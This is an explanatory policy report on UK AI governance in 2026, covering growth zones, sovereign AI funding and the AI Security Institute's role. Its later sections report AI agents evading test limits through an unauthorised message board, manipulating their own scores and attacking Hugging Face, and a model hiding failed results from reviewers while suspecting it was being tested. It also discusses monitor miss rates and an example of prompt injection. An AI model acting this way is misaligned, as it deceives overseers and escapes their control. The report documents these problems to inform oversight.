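Each zone also gets £5 million for local skills and AI adoption. Zones in Scotland and north-east England get cheaper electricity. The UK government said in a policy paper that it offers discounts where extra demand would make the energy system more efficient. Scotland, for instance, often produces more wind power than the grid can carry south.

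Getting electricity is usually the slowest part of building a data centre. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, a construction newsletter (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), quotes figures that the energy regulator, Ofgem, published in July. About 315 data centre projects, with a combined demand of 73 gigawatts (GW), were waiting for a grid connection. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. Only about 2 GW of data centres were already connected.

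The government wants 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, according to HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 October. The queue for grid connections is twelve times that size. Many of the projects in it will probably never be built, so the difficulty is identifying the serious ones and connecting them first. Healey promised faster connections in the Budget, but a day later Koopman (2026) reported in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that projects were also being delayed in planning.

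### The five zones

By January 2026 the government had designated five zones and planned to add a few more. Narayan told MPs that each was linked to a local industry.

| Zone | Local industry | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire (Culham) | Nuclear fusion research | Existing supply at a government site |
| North East | Financial services | Discounted |
| Lanarkshire | Semiconductors | Discounted, with a new local grid |
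| South Wales | Compound semiconductors | – |
| North Wales | Clean energy | Small nuclear reactors planned nearby |

The Lanarkshire zone has made the most visible progress since the Taskforce began. In August 2026 its developer, DataVita, secured £300 million to expand one data centre and build another, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). DataVita's managing director said that work was well advanced and that customers had signed up for all the capacity. The National Wealth Fund, a state investor, guaranteed £202 million of the finance. Narayan had told MPs in July that the zones had almost no public financing. The guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if DataVita repays its loans, but they carry much of the risk if it cannot.

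The north-east zone shows why the investment totals need to be treated with caution. Starmer's government said in September 2025 that the zone would attract up to £20 billion of investment. When the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asked about the figure under freedom of information law, DSIT replied that it was an estimate of the investment needed to use all the site's electricity, according to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026). No company had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone. EuropeanPowell advised Spotlight on its research, so this is a critic's account, but it is based on DSIT's own answer.

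In January DSIT credited the five zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. The investment figure may include much money that nobody has promised. In February an MP raised a similar problem with the jobs figure, asking how many of the jobs were in construction and how many were permanent (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Zones*, 2026). Building a data centre usually takes far more people than running one.

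### Energy and local opposition

On 27 October, the day before the Budget, Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* accused the government of shutting the public out of decisions about the zones. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 84 per cent of ministers' meetings on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental groups and two community groups, both after deciding to put a zone in the area. The government had held no national consultation and published no national assessment of the environmental effects. Spotlight wants a pause on new AI data centres until there are strict rules.

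Narayan had given part of the government's reply in July, when he told MPs that the zones were local plans, not imposed by London. But a mayor's support for a bid does not mean that residents next to the site have agreed to it, and Spotlight found no independent consultation with them in any of the places chosen.

The Treasury's covenant went further. It included these tests for data centres:

- They should pay the full energy costs that they create.
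- They should agree a plan with local people for investment in the area.
- They should use no more than 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, and limit their use of public water.
- They should create lasting local jobs and apprenticeships.

The tests are voluntary for most developers. A "strategic" data centre has to meet them only if its developer wants extra help from the government.

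The Treasury also argued that data centres could lower household bills, because more users would share the energy system's fixed costs. That is possible where the grid has spare capacity. If the data centres need expensive new lines or power stations, bills will fall only if the companies pay for them.

The dispute over data centres continued after the covenant. *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) described mounting opposition in November from people who live near the sites. The growth minister said that construction would continue because data centres were "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

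### British AI companies and dependence on America

Narayan set out the government's approach to AI companies on 8 July, twelve days before Burnham took office, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said Britain would concentrate on a few areas where it was already strong, such as drug discovery, new materials and computer vision, rather than spend large sums on its own rival to the leading American language models.

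The main instrument is Sovereign AI. It began as a small team that Kyle promised in January 2025 would have the agility of the Vaccine Taskforce, and since April 2026 it has been a venture fund with up to £500 million. It invests in young British companies and can also offer them faster visas and free computing. The UK Sovereign AI Fund gives the size of its investments as £1 million to £10 million in one place on its website and £1 million to £20 million in another. It announced three investments in November alone:

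- Potential Sciences, which uses AI to help design medicines (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026))
- Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026))
- Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026))

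Healey added £60 million to the fund in October, along with money for chip design in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

These sums matter to a start-up but are tiny by industry standards. The fund offers up to a million hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, which is enough to run about 114 of them for a year. Narayan told the committee that he had negotiated for 100,000 GPUs to come to Britain. That many could do the same work in ten hours.

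The government does not expect Britain to become self-sufficient. Narayan defined sovereignty as Britain's ability to get the technology it needs and shape it according to British values. He planned to secure enough foreign chips now, buy from more suppliers, and build British products in a few areas where other countries would come to need them. The plan is realistic for a medium-sized economy, but the three foreign alternatives to Nvidia that he named, Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, are all American. Buying from them would make Britain less dependent on a single company but leave it exposed to decisions by the American government.

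The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, gave a recent example of that risk, saying the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in the previous few weeks. He also cited a *Financial Times* report that Burnham's team was worried about relying too much on America. Data raises a similar problem, because the US Cloud Act can require American companies to hand over information they store abroad. A DSIT minister said in March 2026 that the department had made no central assessment of what the Act meant for government data, *Computer Weekly* reported.

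Byrne also put to Narayan an objection from Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, that the growth zones gave American companies cheap British electricity. Narayan replied that Britain could not have home-grown AI companies in the NHS or national security without data centres in the country. He accepted that 70 to 75 per cent of the value of a data centre went to chips, which mostly come from elsewhere. If that held for the zones' £28.2 billion, about £20 billion would go on chips. Narayan hoped that Britain would make some of its own chips within three to five years, and Fractile is an early bet on that.

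### The Taskforce and BIST

The Taskforce sets the strategy for growth, but BIST has controlled most of the programmes since Burnham closed DSIT.

| Programme | In charge | Where it overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AI strategy | AI Taskforce | BIST runs most of the growth programmes |
| AI Growth Zones | BIST | The Treasury wrote the covenant |
| Sovereign AI | BIST | The Cabinet Office announces its investments |
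| AI adoption by businesses | Probably BIST | Part of the Taskforce's aim of growth |
| Research on AI and jobs | OPMC and the Treasury | BIST has the brief for workers' rights |

In practice the division is less clear. The Cabinet Office published the news about Lanarkshire and all three of Sovereign AI's November investments. In August it announced another investment, in a chip company, jointly with the business department (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026)). This is most likely because Narayan has a post in both departments and speaks for whichever is convenient.

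This division of responsibility works well enough while things are going well. If a zone fell years behind, Reynolds would be responsible for the zone and Narayan for the strategy that depended on it, but neither would be responsible for the electricity grid.

### How firms use AI

Starmer's government wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other country in the G7. In autumn 2025 a little under a quarter of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that they used some form of AI, up from about a tenth two years earlier. The three ministers who gave evidence to the committee on 8 July did not offer a newer figure.

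A count of users also gives little information about how they use AI. McDougall told the committee that adoption was often "quite widespread but quite shallow", with people still experimenting and unsure how far to trust the technology. John Cooper, a Conservative MP, relayed an account from Newcastle University of a well-known company that had asked the university to "give us AI" but had no idea what it wanted the AI to do.

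McDougall thought earlier schemes had failed because they treated cost and advice as separate problems. One of them, Help to Grow, offered small firms discounts on software but not enough help choosing and using it, so few took up the offer. He also thought firms would hold back if they feared they could never switch suppliers. He was working with technology companies on a clearer set of products and advice, which he hoped to have ready by the end of the summer.

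The government launched a £200 million fund for AI skills and adoption in June (Computer Weekly, *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption*, 2026). It is also expanding BridgeAI, an older scheme that gives firms advice and funding. The strategy behind the spending was less settled. Byrne asked whether the priority was the technology industry, the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy, or the many unproductive firms outside them. When he suggested that ministers were still figuring it out, McDougall agreed that there was "an element of that". The choice now falls to the Taskforce because it is a question of strategy.

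### Jobs and pay

Narayan told the committee that AI companies were growing very fast. The industry took about 180 days to add $1 billion of revenue in 2023, but less than two days by July 2026. Studies comparing AI's abilities with the tasks in people's jobs also suggested that it could affect a large share of work. But Narayan said there was no sign so far of a net loss of jobs in Britain, or of any consistent pattern by age, sex or region.

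Narayan expected AI to affect different people from earlier technologies. Computers had tended to help well-paid office workers, women and people in cities, but measures based on job tasks suggested that well-paid office jobs and jobs that many women do were the most exposed to AI. He stressed that this was theory. Exposure does not necessarily lead to unemployment, because AI that does part of a job may make the person doing the rest more valuable.

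Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, called the evidence on job losses "quite inconclusive". That is fair, but national totals are slow to show problems. A law firm that stops hiring trainees makes nobody redundant, and hiring by other employers may offset the change in the totals.

The AI Economics Institute is meant to provide better evidence. The previous Chancellor announced it in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and it grew out of a smaller unit on the future of work. Simon Johnson, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, chairs it. In June it published its first major research, which used data from private companies to track jobs in near real time. The Labour MP Justin Madders complained that the original unit had produced little since January, and Narayan could not say how many people worked at the institute. Healey has since promised £10 million a year for research on how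 AI will change jobs and industry.

Even if jobs survive, workers may not share in the gains. Byrne said that British productivity and wages had begun to diverge around 2004, and that he had not heard any Cabinet member explain boldly how AI would lead to higher pay. Dearden answered that employers needed to involve their staff in how they used AI. That day her department opened a consultation on technology that monitors people at work, with options including new regulation. Vallance had promised a consultation on this almost eighteen months earlier.

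### "Good growth in every postcode"

When Burnham announced Vallance's appointment, he said he wanted AI to power "a new industrial revolution that drives good growth in every postcode". HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) uses "good growth in every postcode" more broadly, as the title of a chapter. The Treasury says it will achieve this growth by giving places control over their economies and backing "a new wave of wealth creators". Burnham seems to mean that poorer areas should get good jobs, higher pay and some say in how this happens, without waiting for London's wealth to reach them.

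AI could easily have the opposite effect, because the companies, investors and specialists are mostly in a few cities and five zones cannot cover the country. Dan Aldridge, the Labour MP for Weston-super-Mare, told the committee that hundreds of constituencies are outside the city regions, where skills and internet access can be quite different. He asked whether the government had a strategy for them. McDougall did not name one, but he described an experiment in Barnsley, a former mining town in Yorkshire, where the government and technology companies are concentrating their help to see what works for high street shops, small manufacturers and public services.

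In August, Reynolds called the Lanarkshire investment "proof" that the zones were contributing to good growth in every postcode. But DataVita had only just raised the money, and the announcement covered one area.

Better evidence would take several years. The economy grew by 0.7 per cent in the three months to August 2026, but too many other things affect national growth for anyone to say how much of that was due to AI. Researchers could learn more by comparing pay and output per hour in Lanarkshire with those in similar places that have no zone, and by counting the jobs that remain after construction ends. Outside the zones, they could check whether small firms in Barnsley were using AI for more of their work than firms in similar towns, and whether their profits and wages had risen faster. This would require data on how those firms were doing before the experiment began.

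## The AI Security Institute's move to the centre

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of Rishi Sunak's 2023 taskforce, moved to the centre of government in July 2026 along with the AI strategy. It is now in the same part of government as the AI Taskforce, which aims to get more people to use AI, but it is a separate body that looks for ways AI could do harm.

### What the Institute does

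In a typical test, a company gives AISI's researchers access to an unreleased model. The researchers measure how well it does dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network. They also try to get round the safeguards meant to stop it from helping criminals. The company receives the results and decides what to change, and AISI cannot block the release.

The work on safeguards needs specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to trick AI systems. This work helps governments understand the risks and developers make their systems more secure, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

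AISI also measures how quickly models are improving. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September, Narayan (2026) told MPs that tests from May showed rapid progress in hacking and other cyber tasks. The length of the tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Researchers usually measure length by the time a human expert would need. At that pace, if the best model could complete a one-hour task in December 2024, the best model in May 2026 could complete a task of about ten hours. The newest models were already well ahead of the trend.

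In another study, the AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A dangerous ability that AISI finds in a closed American model may therefore be free to download about half a year later. AISI can test an open-weight model without permission once it is released, but by then anyone else can download it too.

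The institute has also published a study in the journal *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect.

AISI is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre to help the government plan how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an incident could spread faster than those that governments usually plan for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In his September statement, Narayan named AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported agents going beyond what their operators intended.

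### Testing by agreement

No law obliges companies to show AISI their models, so the Institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers, including a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. AISI's experts help companies by finding faults to fix before release, but the companies can stop cooperating at any time.

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing *Politico*, write that AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". If a company had launched a model during the interruption, the public would have had access to it before AISI did.

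AISI still has no power to demand access. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (formerly the Business and Trade Committee), warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will share models before release, disclose incidents or act when AISI's assessment differs from their own. It lists the lack of statutory powers for access among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The government does not appear to have closed that gap since.

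Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but such a law would have limited effect. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and, as the committee noted, outside British jurisdiction. A company that faced a British legal duty and a contrary request from the White House might delay its British launch.

### Staff, money and legal status

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector, and call the technical staff its most critical asset. It has also lost some of them, including Geoffrey Irving, the best-known recruit of its early months, who gave evidence to MPs in October as co-founder and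 chief scientist of another organisation, Resolution.

On 24 October the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury said the money was to test new systems, carry out research and develop technical standards. The increase is more than the £100 million that the 2023 taskforce started with, but if it covers several years, the annual increase will be much smaller.

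In law, AISI is a group of civil servants inside a department. No Act of Parliament created it, so a Prime Minister can rename, move or close it as easily as Burnham closed DSIT. Starmer's government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in 2025 and gave it closer ties with the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

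In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when the government created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and argued that a government needs expertise as well as laws. The inspectors had both, including the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent, whereas AISI has at least 100 experts but no right of entry.

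### From DSIT to the Prime Minister's office

The fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, transferred responsibility for AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. Two days later the Cabinet Office specified that it would go to the OPMC, and referred to "the existing AI Security Institute" separately from the new Taskforce. AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT on 30 November.

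| | AI Taskforce | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Carry out the AI strategy and spread the use of AI | Test advanced models and research their risks |
| Run by | Ollie Ilott | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |
| Staff | Unpublished | Over 100 technical experts |
| New money in autumn 2026 | None announced | £120 million |
| Power over AI companies | None | None |

Narayan speaks for both in Parliament. His junior post at DSIT also covered AISI, as Akin Gump noted.

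Ilott was responsible for AISI at DSIT and now runs the Taskforce, but the government does not appear to have said whether AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, answer to him. If they do, the official who has to get AI into public services also manages the people who might advise against a particular model. If they answer directly to Dame Antonia Romeo, they are more independent of the Taskforce but must compete for the attention of the head of the civil service.

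The two bodies' work also overlaps more than it did in July, when safety was not among the Taskforce's stated aims. In its October press release, the Cabinet Office described new measures against AI incidents as first steps and said the Taskforce was leading "wider work".

Jade Leung is now both AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's Security Advisor. In her previous two jobs, she helped to run AISI's tests and could tell the Prime Minister directly what they meant. The Cabinet Office said she would continue to give strategic advice and also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

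Her new posts let her explain AISI's findings to the Taskforce, but neither has a published reporting line to Burnham. Her work as an official also went beyond safety. When she stepped back, Narayan credited her with helping to establish the AI Growth Zones as well as building AISI.

### The hearing of 13 October

The day after Narayan's speech, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held a three-hour session on AI safety. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described leaving over safety concerns. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta then answered questions, including some about how they worked with AISI.

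The officials came last. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the panel consisted of:

- Henry de Zoete, director at AISI
- Cat Little, permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office
- Alexandra Jones, a director general at BIST

Little, already named as BIST's next permanent secretary, was in the odd position of appearing before BIST's committee on behalf of the Cabinet Office.

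Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said the next day that senior officials had admitted at the session that "the Government has still not decided how or when it will act" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Byrne did not say which officials, and he was arguing for new rules at the time.

But his summary fits what ministers were saying. Narayan had promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary" without committing to a law on access to models. The Cabinet Office would only "explore" adding protections against AI risks to a cyber security bill. Civil servants cannot announce a decision their ministers have not made, so the admission probably reflects the ministers' position more than AISI's. Five weeks later the committee made its own recommendations, including on access.

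The committee that examined AISI most closely in public that autumn does not formally cover it, because AISI is not part of BIST.

### Is it better off near the Prime Minister?

The simplest argument for the move is speed, because AISI's findings no longer have to pass through a separate department before they reach No 10. AISI's directors signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November, and No 10 published it the next day. But Leung already had direct access to the Prime Minister when AISI was in DSIT, so the gain is smaller than it looks, at least until Burnham appoints a new adviser.

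The dispute with the White House is a better argument for the move. A junior minister in a small department could have done little about a request from the American government, but a Prime Minister can raise it with the President, and is more likely to if the affected body is in his own office. Access to American models affects trade and intelligence as well as safety, so it involves the kind of trade-offs that Philip Torr, the Oxford engineer, wanted the centre to make.

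AISI could also help the government buy AI. Suppose the Taskforce wants an assistant that reads claimants' emails in job centres, and AISI finds that a hidden instruction in an email can make the underlying model reveal other people's records. If the two teams talk every week, the Taskforce can drop the product or demand a fix before anyone signs a contract. The Taskforce would still need other tests, because AISI mostly looks for serious dangers and could not tell a job centre manager whether the assistant gives good advice about benefits.

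Cavanaugh and Camilleri support a limited role of this kind. They want AISI to help set requirements for British firms that check AI systems, especially systems used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify the firms, and public bodies could choose from them. They don't want AISI to lead the introduction of AI in the public sector, because that would overstretch its technical staff. Their plan would still take AISI beyond research, and they accept that ministers would have to decide to widen its mandate.

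The objections in July were also mostly practical. Trade groups and a peer worried that AISI would lose momentum. The new funding and restored access to models have partly addressed those objections.

AISI's independence is probably the more serious problem, though few people seem to have argued about it in public. In the job centre example, Burnham might already have announced a start date for the assistant. AISI's directors would then have to bring bad news to the office that had made the promise. Even without an order to change a result, they could delay publication or describe the fault as something to fix later, and few outsiders would know.

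Ministers also increasingly present safety work as a way to increase AI adoption. HM Treasury wrote that its security package, which included AISI's £120 million, would "help drive adoption across businesses and public services". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly argued that people will not use AI widely unless they trust it. That is reasonable, but trust is only worth having if AISI is free to report that a model is unsafe, and a government that funds testing to reassure people may not welcome such a report.

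The conflict of interest is older than the move, because DSIT also promoted AI. Around the time of the 2025 renaming, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, GovInsider reported, while AISI was testing Anthropic's models. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to support a new government biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The move has brought AISI closer to the politician whom an embarrassing result would damage most.

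AISI's habit of publishing gives it some protection, since other researchers would notice if it stopped reporting on a subject. But it has no legal right to publish against a minister's wishes. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, is also publicly funded and its findings are often awkward for the Chancellor, but an Act of Parliament guarantees its discretion over its work. If ministers legislate to give AISI access to models, they could include the same guarantee in the bill.

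## The government's turn to AI safety in autumn 2026

In July 2026 the government gave the AI Taskforce aims for public services and growth but none for safety. In the following months, OpenAI lost control of a test, British researchers temporarily lost access to new models, and hackers disrupted the benefits system. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He said that keeping people in control of it would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20.

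### September: the Hugging Face attack and its consequences

Dame Chi Onwurah sent Narayan a House of Commons letter on 4 September about the test at OpenAI. In July several of the company's agents had got round the limits of the test by exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Onwurah asked what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework, what rules there were on reporting such incidents, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

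The figures AISI gave Burnham in November make the incident look worse. According to ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), they show that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, so a duty to report incidents would not have helped before then.

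More than 70 MPs and peers wanted to go much further than reporting rules. They asked Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). In the same week, the PoliticsHome opinion article *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026) called for new laws on AI.

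The issue also reached Prime Minister's Questions, where Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was keeping its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10 per cent. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that OpenAI might also withhold a model, and that Anthropic had now done so twice in a month. The White House had asked for these delays.

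Narayan set out his position on regulation during this dispute, in reply to a letter of 16 September from Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Writing a week later, Narayan (2026) denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the previous week. He said he had instead published an article in *The Times*, and he enclosed a copy. Two months after the Taskforce's launch, its minister was describing the safety and security of the British people as the government's "overriding priority". He also told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration, which left open the possibility of legislation without promising it.

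### October: the speech, the hearing and the inquiry

Narayan repeated the message in public on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London. He said the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe, and that this was why Burnham had given him a seat at the Cabinet table. In July he had described the seat more generally, as a sign of the Prime Minister's commitment to AI.

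Narayan cited a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, and a planned ban on social media for under-16s, as evidence that the government would act. Both show that ministers are willing to confront technology companies. But they address harms that people had already suffered, while a law on the most advanced models would mainly have to address harms that have not happened yet. He also said that capable models "distributed openly" made it impossible for Britain to be an isolated island. Even a strict British law would not keep a model out of the country once anyone could download it.

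The next day Byrne's committee heard from people who thought the danger was close. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called four researchers to its first panel:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group
- Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher
- Steven Adler, chief scientist of Guidelight AI Standards
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of AISI and now at Resolution

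The committee then put their evidence to the companies. Lord Booth-Smith, who was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in No 10, appeared for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. Byrne said afterwards that the session had produced warnings of "catastrophic risks" and shown "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be.

On 14 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance. It plans to hold short investigations, return to questions that ministers have not answered, and track what they promise, rather than finish with a single report. One of its first tasks was to compare the protections proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with what it had heard about companies' safety tests and incident reports. The format suits a subject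 that changes every few months, and it makes it harder for ministers to avoid questions by delaying.

### The £500 million in the Budget

The Budget on 28 October included £500 million for AI and cyber security, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the new money is for testing the most advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

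No 10 did not say how it would divide the money or over how many years. The total probably includes the £120 million the Chancellor had announced for AISI four days earlier, which would leave £380 million for everything else. AISI was already well funded by international standards. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

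The Taskforce wants the same schools, hospitals and councils to use more AI, so better defences could help it indirectly. There is no public sign that the Taskforce will receive any of the £500 million.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected a cyberattack on the night of Thursday 26 November. Early the next morning, it told the public in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) that it had taken some services offline as a precaution. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was helping to investigate.

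The affected services included the websites for the state pension, Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Universal Credit's 8.4 million claimants could not open their online journals, where they report changes and exchange messages with job centre staff, so some might miss deadlines. Regular payments, about 2.5 million a day, were due to continue, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). On the Saturday, the department still had no date for restoring the websites. Citizens Advice's guide for claimants, *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, covers missing payments, backdating new claims, and avoiding sanctions and scams.

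AI was probably involved in the attack, but nobody has published proof. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, called the attack "a serious cyber incident" and said he could not yet say what had caused it. Two days later, Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. No 10 was more cautious in writing, saying that the "speed and nature" of the attack suggested AI use and that investigations were continuing. ABC News reported that the authorities had not identified the attackers. The government has not said which AI tools it suspects, or whether they carried out most of the attack or only helped human hackers work faster.

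Burnham ordered three pieces of work:

1. an urgent investigation into the cause
2. an expert-led review by the DWP of the lessons for the rest of government
3. a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, commissioned by Dame Antonia Romeo

The government also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers, which must report serious attacks within 24 hours. The rules would not have applied to the DWP, where the attack hit one of the government's largest services, because the bill does not cover government services. Ministers will propose an amendment, but it only commits them to review whether the bill should cover government services.

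Six days before the attack, the DWP and the Cabinet Office announced the Liverpool project, whose tools are meant to combine information from different services. The attack makes the security of that information more pressing, whatever part AI turns out to have played in it.

### What recursive self-improvement means

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next model, while people set the goals and check the results. Recursive self-improvement would remove people from this process. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines it as an AI system proposing changes to itself or its successor, making them, testing them and adopting them without human involvement. The process is "recursive" because each improved model works on the next improvement. If a better model is also a better AI researcher, the model after it may arrive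 sooner.

How quickly this would happen depends on how much each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose people take twelve months to build a model. If each model halves the time needed to build the next, the following ones take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole series takes less than two years however many models follow. If each model saves only a tenth of the time, five models take about four years, compared with five years with no speed-up. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Experiments also need chips and electricity, which would limit the pace however good the AI became at designing experiments.

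### AISI's letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter on Sunday 29 November. They argued that AI is speeding up its own development and that people are losing the ability to check what it does.

At the start of the year, an OpenAI researcher directed about half a day of work by AI agents per working day. By the time of the letter, the figure was almost six eight-hour days, as ai-monitor reports. The agents finished nearly half of the several-hour research tasks without human help. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) adds that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

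Some of the agents' six days of work is bound to be wasted or duplicated, so it does not make research six times faster. The best measure of the overall effect comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Ginns and colleagues, METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. This effect is large, although people were still supervising the work.

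AI's hacking skills are growing quickly too. In September, Narayan told MPs that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every five months. AISI's earlier estimate was eight months, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

On the second argument, de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend. Companies therefore have to monitor what their models do, but the models do too much for people to check it all. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automatic monitor flagged roughly 100,000 records, and people looked at about 50 of them.

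Using AI to inspect other AI has its own problems. When AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, to check records of another model's behaviour, it missed 19 per cent of the known violations. It missed 51 per cent when AISI also gave it the other model's written reasoning, which may have contained plausible excuses. In AISI's own tests, Astra hid failed results from reviewers. It also suspected in 85 per cent of the runs that it was being tested, although AISI had tried to disguise the tests. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently at work, so good test results are less reassuring than they used to be.

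The directors' main conclusion was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called themselves "highly uncertain" about it. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. This possible delay is the main reason to act before anyone has proof. People can use the same argument to justify almost any precaution at any time, which is a weakness, but the figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR give it more support than it would have had a year earlier.

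### The Liaison Committee and the four guardrails

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. Byrne, a member, asked how Burnham planned to protect the country from AI-enabled attacks and from systems that were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe.

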